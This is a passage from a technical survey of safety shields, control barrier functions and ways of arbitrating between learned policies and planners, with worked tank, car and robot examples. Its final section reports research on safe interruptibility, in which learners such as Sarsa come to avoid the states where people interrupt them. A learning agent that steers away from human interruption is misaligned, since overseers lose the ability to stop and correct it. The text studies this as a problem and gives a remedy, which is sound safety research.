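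This holds only relative to the model. If a real household never draws more than half a litre a second, closing the valve at 3 litres is harmless, but the shield still blocks it because the model allows draws of up to a litre a second. Many shields are also more restrictive than their models require. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024), which extends temporal logic to rules about numbers, reports that engineers usually don't compute the most permissive shield because the computation is too demanding or never finishes.

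### Why a veto needs a safe alternative

When an arbiter vetoes a command, the machine still does something, which may be the wrong thing to do. A valve stays as it is, and a car whose steering command is vetoed continues in its current direction.

A checker that looks only one second ahead can end up vetoing every action. Suppose the valve is open, the tank holds 2 litres, and the policy proposes to close the valve. The level can fall no lower than 1 litre in the next second, so the checker approves. One second later the level is 1 litre. Keeping the valve closed could empty the tank, and opening it would break the three-second rule. The checker vetoes both, the valve stays closed, and the tank may run dry, even though the checker never approved an action that could break a rule within a second.

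Formal definitions can hide this problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) points out that a shield for an "avoid these states" rule may block every action. A theorem about all policies that choose permitted actions then holds vacuously, because there are no such policies.

A veto guarantees safety only if every state the machine can reach under the arbiter has a safe action, and the arbiter takes such an action whenever it rejects a proposal. In a drone example from Könighofer and colleagues, one grid cell lies diagonally next to a building. Whether the drone flies north or east from this cell, the wind may push it into the building. The shield can't help once the drone is there, so it has to keep the drone out of that cell. If the drone gets there anyway because the model was wrong, Könighofer and colleagues suggest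 a predefined response such as landing, or the least risky action available, but neither is guaranteed to be safe.

### Two correct shields with no common action

Suppose one team builds a shield for the tank's level limits and another builds one for the three-second rule. The level shield blocks any action that could take the level to 0 or 100 in the next second. The timing shield blocks any change of setting that comes too soon. Each shield is correct and interferes as little as its own rule allows.

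An arbiter now permits only the actions that both shields permit. The tank holds 2 litres, the valve is open, and the policy proposes to close it. The level shield permits this because at least 1 litre will remain, and the timing shield permits it because the valve has been open for a while. A second later, the tank holds 1 litre. The level shield now permits only opening the valve, while the timing shield permits only keeping it closed, so the policy has no permitted action.

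The safe sets show the same problem. Every state between 1 and 99 litres is safe under the level limits, because the controller could always open or close the valve in time if there were no other rule. Every state is safe under the timing rule, because the controller can always leave the valve alone. The overlap of the two sets contains the state with 1 litre and a valve that closed a second ago, from which no action is certain to keep the system in the overlap. *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) states more generally that a machine with continuous motion can stay within several constraints at once only if their intersection is itself a set that some control can keep it in.

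Adding rules can leave a set that isn't safe, but the union of two safe sets is always safe, since the machine can follow whichever controller works from its current state. *SafeSpace* (2026) builds on this property of unions, which means that adding fallbacks enlarges the set of safe states. In the van example, an arbiter that can swerve as well as brake can wait longer before it steps in if the next lane is free.

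Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) prove in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that intersecting shields is safe if the shields share at least one action in every state. When they don't, the remedy is to solve one game for all the rules together, as Alshiekh and colleagues did for the tank. Their shield prevents the conflict by blocking the valve from closing at 2 litres, which both separate shields would allow.

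For continuous actions, engineers can test whether several rules conflict in a given state. Suppose the van ahead requires the car to brake at *b* ≥ 6 m/s² and a lorry close behind requires *b* ≤ 4 m/s². Written as b − 6 ≥ 0 and 4 − b ≥ 0, the two rules add up to −2 ≥ 0, which is false, so no braking rate satisfies both. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives the general test for rules of the form cᵢ + dᵢ·u ≥ 0, where *u* is the action. The rules are compatible if there is no way to multiply them by weights of zero or more and add them up so that the terms in *u* cancel and the remaining constant is negative. The test can show that the car has reached a state with no acceptable action, but it does not keep the car out of that state.

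Solving a joint game can take a great deal of computation. Brorholt and colleagues studied a line of cars in which each car must keep between 0 and 200 m from the one in front. Each shield restricts a different car's acceleration, so two shields can't leave a car without an action. But most of the separate shields don't exist, because a car in the middle can't stop the car behind from hitting it, and a damaged car can't guarantee its distance from the car in front.

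They compute each shield on the assumption that the car behind will not cause a crash, which that car's own shield guarantees. The assumptions must run in one direction along the line, because two shields that each relied on the other could both be wrong. For three cars, with the maximum distance cut to 50 m to make the problem smaller, the joint shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 m, the joint computation was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. A shield for a single car took 6.5 seconds, and the team reused it for a line of ten cars.

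### Acting only when both agree

One way to combine a learned policy with a planner is to act only when they agree and otherwise use a fallback. If the planner supplies a set of permitted actions that is a correct shield, any action the two agree on is safe, however bad the policy is. Brorholt and colleagues prove the underlying lemma that removing some of the possible behaviours from a safe system leaves it safe.

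When the policy and the planner disagree, the combined system inherits the planner's guarantee if the fallback action is always one that the planner's shield permits in that state. It also inherits the guarantee if the fallback is a separate controller that can keep the machine safe from any state in the planner's safe set, and that keeps control until the machine is back in that set. The planner's preferred action meets the first condition, but a fixed default may not. For example, if the default for the tank is to close the valve, the policy can empty the tank just by disagreeing with the planner at 1 litre, where opening the valve is the only safe action. Braking by default has the same flaw when a lorry is close behind.

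Without a proof about the planner, its agreement with the policy doesn't guarantee that an action is safe. For example, if both fail to detect a cyclist, both could select a swerve into the cyclist's path.

The rule also makes the policy pointless if the planner proposes a single action and serves as the fallback, because the machine then takes the planner's action whatever the policy proposes. The policy matters only if the planner permits several actions. With continuous actions such as steering angles, the two will almost never propose the same value, so designers need a tolerance of, say, half a degree. The guarantee then holds only if the planner's shield permits every action within that tolerance.

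Finally, the argument covers only rules about what must never happen, so it doesn't guarantee that the car will reach its destination. A policy and a planner that choose different routes may never agree, in which case the fallback will keep the car safely parked.

### When some risk is acceptable

Some machines have no winning states against the worst possible opponent. A drone, for example, can't rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically enough. For such cases, Könighofer and colleagues use probabilities and accept a small risk. Their *probabilistic shield* allows an action if the safest way to continue afterwards keeps the probability of failure within the next *h* steps at or below a threshold ε. They tested it with a 20-step horizon on a simulated delivery drone that had a 5% chance in each cell of being blown off course by wind. The drone learned to fly all the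 way round a building when ε was 0, and to take the shorter path between the buildings when ε was 0.03 or 0.05.

The threshold limits the risk from the present step onwards, assuming that the policy plays safe after this action, but it does not limit the total risk over a run. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps. At each step, the policy can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% chance of failure. The limit for the whole run is also 10%, so the policy may take the risky action only once. But the shield allows it at every step, since the policy could always play safe afterwards. A policy that takes the risk all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

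A small risk per step becomes a large one over a long run. A risk of 0.001 per step gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a car that chooses ten actions a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes. To keep the chance of failure over those 1,000 steps at 1%, the risk per step would have to be about 0.00001.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) examined a common design, the δ-shield, which compares an action's risk with that of the safest action in the same state. One version blocks the action if the difference is too large. In a power-management simulation with a limit of 0.01, a policy that ignored safety reached a bad state with probability 0.479. Adding this δ-shield did not change that probability, because the shield blocked nothing. In several other tests, the same type of shield blocked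 every risk, even though the limit allowed some.

Better tuning would not solve this. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are situations in which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and avoid interfering with any safe policy. Imagine a robot at a junction where chance sends it left or right with equal probability. On each side it can take a good path or a path that always ends in failure, and the limit on the overall probability of failure is 50%. A policy that takes the bad path on only one side is within the limit, but one that takes it on both sides always fails. When the robot has gone left and the policy proposes the bad path, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. Blocking the action may interfere with a safe policy, but allowing the bad path on both sides lets a policy fail every time.

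A shield with a firm limit therefore has to decide in advance where to allow risk, for instance on the left but not on the right. Heck and colleagues call such a shield *saturated* if allowing any further policy would break the limit. They build towards one by going through recorded actions and permitting each if the total risk stays within the limit. This also works while the machine is in use, provided that the shield changes only between runs. If it changed during a run, it could permit the bad path on whichever side the robot had taken, which would let through the policy that always fails.

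In a drone simulation with a risk limit of 0.2, a classical shield allowed 20.7% of the actions that a reckless policy proposed. The shield that updated between runs allowed 53.8% and kept the risk at about 0.16. The δ-shield allowed every action, with a risk of 0.24. The updating shield was slower than the others but handled at least 700 decisions a second in every test.

### When the shield cannot see the whole state

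All the shields so far use the machine's exact state. If a sensor shows only part of the state, the shield can keep a list of every state that fits the observations. Carr and colleagues do this, and allow an action only if the machine can still satisfy the rule whichever listed state is the true one.

Even if each state on the list is safe separately, there may be no action that is safe in all of them. Suppose the gauge on the water tank fails and the level could be 1 litre or 99. Each level is safe by itself if the valve is free to move, but the valve must open at 1 litre and close at 99, so the intersection of permitted actions is empty again. The shield has to prevent this kind of uncertainty or leave the machine a way to reduce it. In one of the study's six simulated tasks, a robot with limited vision has to escape from a faster one. At one point the shield blocks moves to the south and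 east, and the robot scans the whole grid instead, which shortens the list of possible states.

Across the six tasks, a policy without a shield broke the rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while a policy with the shield never broke it. Giving the policy the list of possible states without the shield was not enough to make it safe. The tasks are small; three of them have 270, 331 and 4,232 states. Könighofer and colleagues note that finding the best policy under partial observation is hard and sometimes impossible for any algorithm, so shields for larger problems have to block some safe actions.

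### Rules that require reaching a goal

A drone can avoid crashing by never taking off. A deadline such as "reach the target within 30 minutes" rules this out, but it is still a safety rule because a violation is clear once the 30 minutes have passed. "Eventually reach the target" is a *liveness* rule. No delay, however long, violates it, because the drone might still get there. This makes it unclear when a shield should intervene, since the policy might have reached the goal by itself if the shield had waited.

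One answer is to keep the machine out of dead ends and leave the rest to the policy. Carr and colleagues prove that this is enough to reach the goal eventually if the policy is *fair*, meaning that it tries every permitted action infinitely often in any state it visits infinitely often. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. In the escape task, a policy that chose randomly among the permitted actions reached the goal in only 8% of episodes.

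*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that pushes the policy towards its goals. The shield sets the policy's probabilities for unsafe actions to zero. It also counts how often the machine has passed a place where it could have made progress but didn't. It multiplies this count by an enforcement parameter γ, adds the result to the probability of the action that makes progress, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

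For example, a warehouse robot must keep returning to its charger. At a junction next to the charger, its policy continues working with probability 0.9 and turns towards the charger with probability 0.1. With γ = 0.1, after ten visits without a turn, the weight on turning is 0.1 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.1 and the weight on working is still 0.9. After rescaling, the robot turns with probability 0.55. The shield also drops any action whose probability falls to a threshold. If the threshold is 0.05, the robot must turn after at most 170 visits. Turning resets the count to zero.

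Anand and colleagues prove that a machine with this shield satisfies its rule from any state where that is possible, as long as the policy gives every action a nonzero probability. The proof covers rules that combine things to avoid with goals to reach repeatedly. Minimal interference holds only approximately. For runs of any fixed length, engineers can choose γ and the threshold so that the shield lowers the probability of each run that could still satisfy the rule by less than whatever amount they specify. But a very small γ means a very long wait for the charger.

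Users can also add goals while the machine is running. The guarantee still holds if, when a goal is added, the machine is in a state from which it can satisfy all the goals together. Being able to satisfy each goal separately is not enough.

The team tested the shield on 383 simulated grids where a robot collected rewards and had to keep visiting a target region. For a similar average reward, the robot visited the region much more often with this shield than with one that only made the policy more random. Raising γ increased the visits and lowered the reward, especially when the region was far from the rewards. The team could not compare the shield with the most similar earlier ones because their software was not available. They also applied the shield to a simulated lunar lander whose policy landed safely but not always on the pad.

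### What a shield costs and what its model must get right

Könighofer and colleagues write in a 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM* that the time needed to remove the dangerous states grows only in proportion to the size of the game. That size can still be a problem, because ten variables with ten values each already give ten billion states. The best current methods handle billions of states, but according to the review, real applications may need far more.

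Engineers can make the model smaller by leaving out everything that doesn't affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, a policy played the submarine game *Seaquest* from screen images alone, while the shield read only the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of divers on board from the game's internal state. A real submarine would have to measure these values, and its shield would be only as reliable as the measurements.

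Carr and colleagues prove that a shield with absolute guarantees requires a model of which outcomes are possible, but not of their probabilities. For rules about what to avoid, the model must include every possible outcome. It may also include outcomes that never happen, which only make the shield more cautious. For rules about reaching goals, the model must include exactly the possible outcomes, because the shield could otherwise rely on a route to the goal that doesn't exist.

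The tank shield stops blocking actions once it detects that the tank has done something its model rules out, which its users might not expect. Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won in that case, since no controller could be responsible for such behavior, and every action from then on counts as winning. If a pipe bursts and the shield detects the departure from its model, it therefore stops protecting the tank when protection matters most. Engineers who use this construction would have to add their own fallback for that case.

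Some researchers learn the model from data instead of writing it by hand, but the guarantee then depends on the learned model. The open problems that Könighofer and colleagues list include how to obtain a reliable model and how to keep a guarantee valid as the world changes.

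## Proofs and counterexamples for correcting and averaging actions

A valve has two settings, so a shield can only allow or block each one. Steering angles and braking forces vary continuously, so an arbiter can also change an unsafe proposal just enough to make it safe (projection) or combine two proposals into a compromise (weighting). Projection has a safety proof much like those for switching and shielding, but averaging does not, because the average of two safe actions may cause a crash.

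### The smallest safe correction

Most projection arbiters rely on a *control barrier function*. This is a number h, calculated from the machine's state, that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. The arbiter permits an action if it satisfies the *barrier condition*:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under the action, and α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The condition lets h fall quickly while the machine is far from the edge of the safe set, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all at the edge. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) adopted this form in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* because older conditions never let h fall, so a machine could not approach a limit even from far away.

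When the learned policy proposes an action u₀, the arbiter looks for the action u that the machine can carry out and that

minimises ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

If u₀ already satisfies the condition, the answer is u₀. For many machines, dh/dt depends linearly on the action, so the permitted actions lie on one side of a line or plane. The problem is then a quadratic program, which standard software can solve. It has at most one solution, as *Characterizing Safety* (2019) points out, so the arbiter never has to choose between two equally near corrections.

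Suppose a machine's position x must stay below 10 m and its action u is its velocity in metres per second. Let h = 10 − x. Then dh/dt = −u, and with α = 1 the barrier condition becomes u ≤ 10 − x. At x = 8, proposals of 3 and 5 both become 2, while a proposal of 1 stays unchanged. Because 3 and 5 lead to the same action, a policy in training can lack the information to tell which was worse.

If the policy always proposes 5, the machine moves at full speed until x = 5. From then on the arbiter slows it down, and the remaining gap shrinks from 5 m to 1.84 m after one second and 0.68 m after two. The gap h never reaches zero under any policy that starts with h positive, because h never falls at a rate faster than αh, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt) > 0.

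The value of α determines how early the arbiter intervenes. With α = 5, the condition is u ≤ 5(10 − x), so the arbiter accepts a proposed velocity of 5 until x = 9. The proof assumes continuous corrections, but a real arbiter holds each command until the next check. If it checks every half second with α = 5, it accepts a velocity of 5 at x = 8, and by the next check the machine is at 10.5, past the limit of 10. In this example, the machine stays within the limit if α times the control period is at most 1.

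Ames and colleagues add the machine's task to the same optimisation problem as a softer requirement. In their cruise-control example, a car should hold a set speed and must keep a safe distance from the car in front. The program may let the car drop below the set speed to keep the safe distance, but it may never reduce that distance to hold the speed.

### When no correction exists

The problem has no solution if the machine can't carry out any action that satisfies the condition. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact test for whether a solution exists when there is one barrier condition and each actuator has a separate limit. The arbiter adds up the most that each actuator can contribute to satisfying the condition, and a solution exists if and only if the total is large enough.

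For example, suppose a car's front brakes can contribute up to 5 m/s² of deceleration and its rear brakes up to 2 m/s². The policy proposes 1 from each, but the barrier condition requires a total of 6. Ignoring the brakes' limits, the smallest change would raise each to 3. An arbiter that commanded this would get only 5 in total, because the rear brakes can deliver only 2. The method instead sets the rear brakes to 2 and the front brakes to 4. If the condition required 8, there would be no solution, because the brakes can deliver at most 7 together.

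Autenrieb and colleagues prove that this procedure needs at most one pass per actuator if the original proposal is within the limits. General-purpose solvers stop when their answer has converged numerically, so when one fails, it may be unclear whether a safe action exists. The new method distinguishes between verified commands, problems proved unsolvable, and cases that rounding errors leave undecided.

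The problem can have a solution at one moment and none later. Suppose the machine with the 10 m limit can change its velocity by only 2 m/s each second. At x = 5 the condition allows it to move at 5 m/s. A tenth of a second later it is at x = 5.5, where the condition allows at most 4.5 m/s, but it can't yet go slower than 4.8 m/s, so the problem has no solution. The machine will break the limit, and this was already unavoidable at x = 5, because it needs 6.25 m to stop from 5 m/s and had only 5 m left. The arbiter's barrier ignored stopping distance, so h was positive in states that were not safe.

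The fix is to make speed part of the state and treat acceleration as the action. If h = 4(10 − x) − v², where v is the forward speed, then h is zero or positive whenever the machine can stop by x = 10 when braking at 2 m/s². As with the barrier certificate for the braking car, h stays constant while the machine brakes at this rate, so braking always satisfies the barrier condition. At x = 5, the highest speed in the safe set is about 4.5 m/s.

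Such a function is harder to find for more complicated machines. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which the problem always has a solution in linear systems. In one example, the state must stay outside an ellipse, and a correction exists for every positive α, but only because the control input is unlimited. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) handles limited actuators with an idea from Simplex, building the safe set around a backup controller. It proves that at least one permitted action always exists, even when the arbiter has only an estimate of the state.

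### What model errors do to the guarantee

The calculation of dh/dt uses a model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees are invalid when the real system differs significantly from its model. For projection, though, a small error often causes a small violation.

Suppose an unmodelled current pushes the machine towards the 10 m limit at up to 0.5 m/s. The arbiter still enforces u ≤ 10 − x, but the real velocity can reach 10.5 − x, so the machine may drift past 10 m but never past 10.5 m. This property is called *input-to-state safety*, and *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (2025) describes it as a bound on the worst violation that depends on the size of the disturbance. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that a system under disturbances stays inside a somewhat larger set than the intended one. Engineers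 who know the maximum disturbance can tighten the limit to compensate. Here, enforcing u ≤ 9.5 − x keeps the machine below 10 m despite the current.

*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested a filter of this kind on a real humanoid robot, TOCABI. The robot weighed 102 kg, but its controller's model used a mass of 96 kg. The tests included balancing on one leg and copying the movements of a person wearing motion trackers. They usefully check the filter against a mass error of about 6%, but they can't establish how large an error it tolerates in general.

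Errors in the estimated state can also make the commands jump. Ames and colleagues give conditions under which the corrected command changes smoothly with the state, which should prevent chattering. But the arbiter works from an estimate, and each new measurement can shift that estimate suddenly. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* reports that these shifts caused chattering at the edge of the safe set, and that adding a margin for them helped.

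### When averaging two safe actions causes a crash

Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead of a car. The car clears it by steering fully left (−1) or fully right (+1), and hits it at any steering value between −0.4 and 0.4. The planner proposes −1 and the learned policy proposes +1. If the arbiter averages the two with equal weights, the car steers at 0 and hits the obstacle.

If the policy has weight w and the planner has weight 1 − w, the steering value is 2w − 1, so the car crashes for every w between 0.3 and 0.7, not only when the weights are equal.

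Averaging two proposals u₁ and u₂ is safe for every weight w from 0 to 1 if both proposals are safe and the safe actions in the current state form a *convex* set. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its members. The average (1 − w)u₁ + wu₂ lies on the segment between u₁ and u₂, so it is also in the set. The same is true of three or more proposals, since the arbiter can average two of them and then average the result with the next.

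The actions that satisfy a linear barrier condition form a convex set. Write the condition as c·u ≥ d, and suppose that u₁ and u₂ both satisfy it. Then

c·((1 − w)u₁ + wu₂) = (1 − w)(c·u₁) + w(c·u₂) ≥ (1 − w)d + wd = d.

The weighted average also satisfies the condition if both proposals are safe, but it may not if one is unsafe. In the example with the 10 m limit, velocities of up to 2 are safe at x = 8. If the planner proposes 1 and the policy proposes 5, the average is safe only if the policy's weight is at most 0.25.

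Obstacles usually break convexity because a vehicle can pass on either side but not through the middle. In the van example, full braking and a full swerve are each safe if the next lane is free, but with half of each the car hits the van at about 9 m/s.

When a robot is slow and can stop, averaging two safe actions may keep it safe but leave it stuck. Suppose a barrier condition limits the robot's speed towards a pillar according to the remaining distance. One controller proposes moving forwards and to the left, and the other forwards and to the right. Both velocities satisfy the condition, so their average does too, but their sideways parts cancel. The robot moves straight towards the pillar, slows down as it gets closer, and never gets round it.

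*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) applies the argument to shared control, where a person and an autonomous controller steer a wheelchair or robot together. If the person wants to pass an obstacle on one side and the controller's best route is on the other, averaging their commands with roughly equal weights is unsafe. Giving the controller most of the weight overrides a good human choice, and giving the person most of it means the controller hardly helps. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that this can happen even when nothing in the scene is moving, and that it can be very hard to predict when.

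Trautman did no experiments, but *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) later found such cases with an automated search that varied the position of an obstacle and the behaviour of a simulated person. The search found collisions even when the person's inputs were nearly optimal. Sometimes both inputs were free of collisions but pointed to opposite sides of the obstacle.

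An arbiter can avoid this by selecting one proposal instead of averaging them. If both are safe, so is the selected one. The arbiter can also average probabilities instead of actions, as BlendRL does with a network and a set of logical rules. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2016) mixes two strategies this way, with a weight that depends on the state. If one strategy always steers left and the other always steers right, the mixture steers left or right, but never straight. The mixture is as safe as its parts only if both give unsafe actions zero probability.

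### The case for weighting

Weighting is still popular, for good reasons. It can shift control gradually instead of all at once, as switching does. The machine can use the learned policy in familiar situations and rely more on the planner as situations become stranger. Weighting also doesn't require computing a safe set first.

In shared control, this approach is called *policy blending*. Trautman notes that researchers had widely adopted it, especially for wheelchairs, and cites a 2013 paper in which Dragan and Srinivasa argue that much of the literature can be understood as policy blending. The controller's input often gets more weight when its estimate of the person's goal is more certain.

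Trautman proves that a weighted average is the best compromise between the two sides if each side's preferences follow a normal distribution, which has a single peak. The average is generally no longer the best choice if either side's preferences have more than one peak, as when there are good routes on both sides of an obstacle. Trautman's alternative considers all the good routes and selects one that is safe and close to what the person wants.

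*Bayesian Controller Fusion* applies the first result to a learned policy and a hand-built controller. Each outputs a normal distribution over actions, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that represents its uncertainty. Writing π for the policy and ψ for the hand-built controller, the combined mean is

μ = (μ_π σ_ψ² + μ_ψ σ_π²) / (σ_π² + σ_ψ²).

The less certain controller gets the smaller weight. In the steering example, suppose the policy proposes +1 with a standard deviation of 1 and the hand-built controller proposes −1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The policy's weight is about 0.04, so the car steers safely at −0.92.

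The team trained ten networks in simulation and used both the uncertainty of each network and the disagreement among them to set σ_π. They then tested the system on real robots without further training. A wheeled robot had to follow two routes through a cluttered office. The learned policy alone crashed on both. The hand-built controller completed them in 274 and 277 seconds, and the combination took 135 and 117. On one route, the networks' uncertainty rose where the policy alone had crashed, and control shifted mostly to the hand-built controller.

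With a robot arm, the learned policy reached 78.6% of its targets, while the hand-built controller and the combination each reached 98.2%. The combination also scored about a third higher on a standard measure of how easily the arm can move from its current position. These results are good evidence that confidence weighting can keep much of a policy's skill without its worst failures. But the combination's reliability probably came from the hand-built controller, since their success rates were the same.

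*Probabilistic logic shields* apply weighting to the safety of each action rather than to two proposals. In the version by Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, a network estimates facts such as the probability of an obstacle ahead, and logical rules turn these into the probability that an action is safe. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by this number and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

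π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) P(safe|s, a) / P_π(safe|s)

The denominator is the average probability of safety under the original policy. In the paper's example, an obstacle is ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating into it causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Suppose, to simplify, that the policy accelerates half the time and otherwise takes a completely safe action. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.14/0.64, or about 0.22, and raises the probability of a safe outcome from 0.64 to 0.84.

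Yang and colleagues prove that this shield never makes a policy less safe. If X is the probability that the policy's chosen action is safe, the average safety is E[X] without the shield and E[X²]/E[X] with it. The variance of X, E[X²] − E[X]², can't be negative, so the new average is at least as large as the old one. The proof covers one step at a time and uses the shield's own estimates of safety. The car in the example still accelerates 22% of the time, although each attempt has a 72% chance of causing a crash. A veto with almost any reasonable threshold would block that action.

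In tests on simple games, violations remained even when the sensors were perfect, partly because the shield looked only a step or two ahead. In a version of *Pacman* with one ghost, the shield reduced violations during training from roughly 6,400 to 4,600. In a separate test, looking three steps ahead instead of one cut violations by about 30%, but a four-step version took 27 seconds to evaluate, compared with 0.01 seconds for one step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that writing exact rules for several steps can also be cumbersome.

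In a racing game, a probabilistic method that reweighted actions led to fewer violations than a shield that rejected unsafe ones, but mostly because it also penalised the policy for unsafe behaviour during training. With no shield, violations measured 0.60 on the study's scale. The rejecting shield raised this to 0.84 because its rules ignored the car's momentum, while the probabilistic method lowered it to 0.21. Without the penalty, the probabilistic method barely improved on having no shield (0.58), whereas the penalty alone lowered the figure to 0.14.

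### Confident and wrong

All these methods need a good measure of confidence. A measure is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. Among 1,000 manoeuvres that a calibrated network rates as 99% likely to be safe, about 990 should be safe.

Even perfect calibration holds only on average. Suppose the network gets all 990 of the daylight manoeuvres right and all ten of the night ones wrong. It is calibrated over the whole set, but its confidence is useless at night. If the car moves to a place with longer nights, the network will no longer be calibrated.

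Networks can also assign high confidence to wrong outputs in situations unlike their training data. Training several networks and measuring their disagreement helps, because their outputs often differ where they had no training examples. But they may all make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't show that they have learned the right output. In *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, the networks sometimes agreed closely for a brief period early in training only because they all produced values near zero.

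The hand-built controller's confidence can be just as doubtful. The method estimates it by adding simulated sensor noise and measuring how much the output varies, but the engineers set a minimum for that variation. In practice, this minimum usually determined the result, so the weight depended on the engineers' choice. A larger minimum gave the learned policy more control.

The formula also doesn't account for disagreement between the two controllers. If they propose −1 and +1 to avoid an obstacle, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, the combined action is 0 with a standard deviation of 0.14. The system then hits the obstacle, and is more confident in that action than either controller was in its own proposal. This happens because the formula treats the proposals as independent measurements of one correct action, when there are two correct actions. The paper introducing the method acknowledges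 that averaging confident, opposed proposals could be unsafe, and suggests using a distribution with several peaks instead.

Confidence weighting gives at best a statistical guarantee, which holds only in situations like those used to check the machine's calibration. Even there, small risks add up over thousands of decisions.

### Filtering the weighted action

An arbiter can recover the guarantee by weighting the actions first and then passing the result through a veto or a projection. The safety proofs for these filters hold for any proposal, including a weighted one whose weights are badly wrong. Poor weights can still make the car slow or uncomfortable.

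The arbiter has to apply the safety filter after averaging the proposals, because the average of two safe actions can be unsafe. Steering actions of −1 and +1 both avoid the obstacle, but their average, 0, steers straight into it.

In that example, −0.4 and +0.4 are equally near to 0, so a projection of the average would need a rule for breaking the tie. The choice should also stay the same so that the car doesn't alternate between turning left and right. A veto could instead replace the average with one of the original proposals.

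*A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind for a remote-controlled robot arm. The system averages the target hand positions set by the person and the autonomous controller, then computes joint movements subject to a barrier condition.

In simulated runs without a person, the arm had to pass through the openings of a shelf-like frame, following a path that deliberately cut into the edges. It averaged 44.1 collisions per run with no obstacle avoidance, 19.3 with a penalty for getting close to obstacles, and 16.8 with the barrier condition. With moving obstacles, the averages were 13.4, 1.6 and 2.1. Time spent in collision was much shorter under the barrier condition than under the penalty. Collisions remained because the software moved the arm in discrete steps, enforced a simplified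 condition only approximately, and ignored how fast the obstacles were moving. The filter still reduces risk with these shortcuts, but the guarantee no longer holds.

Ten people then used the system in virtual reality to move cubes through a cluttered scene. Blending without the barrier condition tended to cause more collisions than leaving the person in sole control of the target. Adding the barrier condition to the blend reduced collisions, but the fewest occurred with the barrier condition and no blending. The group was too small for firm conclusions.

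## Theory of how a learner adapts to being overridden

The safety proofs for switching, vetoes and projection hold whatever the learned policy proposes. They do not cover how its proposals will change if it keeps learning while an arbiter overrides it. The policy may learn to propose safe actions by itself or keep proposing unsafe ones indefinitely. It may also learn to seek out situations in which the arbiter rarely intervenes.

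### The robot that stops going outside

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important task of carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing. Going out for a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors and sort. The interventions changed the task the robot was learning, even though the designers had chosen the right rewards.

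Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy rather than as an event in its surroundings. When someone presses the button, the robot follows an *interruption policy*, such as stopping. A learner is *safely interruptible* if, however often people interrupt it, it eventually chooses the actions that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

Whether a learner has this property can depend on one term in its update rule. *Q-learning* keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where *r* is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over all actions a′. *Sarsa* uses r + γQ(s′, a′) instead, where a′ is the action the machine takes next. If an interruption forces a bad action in s′, Sarsa lowers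 its estimate of the action that led there, while Q-learning still uses the value of the best action in s′, as if the machine were free to take it.

A two-state example shows the effect. In state 1, action *b* earns 0.9 and leaves the machine where it is, while action *a* earns 1 and moves it to state 2. In state 2, *a* earns 1 again, but an interruption forces the machine to take *b*, which earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, always choosing *a* is worth 2 without interruptions. If at least half of the visits to state 2 end in an interruption, choosing *a* in state 1 is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75, even if the machine earns 1 at every later step. This is less than the 1.8 it would get by staying in state 1 forever. Sarsa therefore learns to avoid the state where people interrupt it, while Q-learning still prefers *a*.

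Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update after an interruption uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

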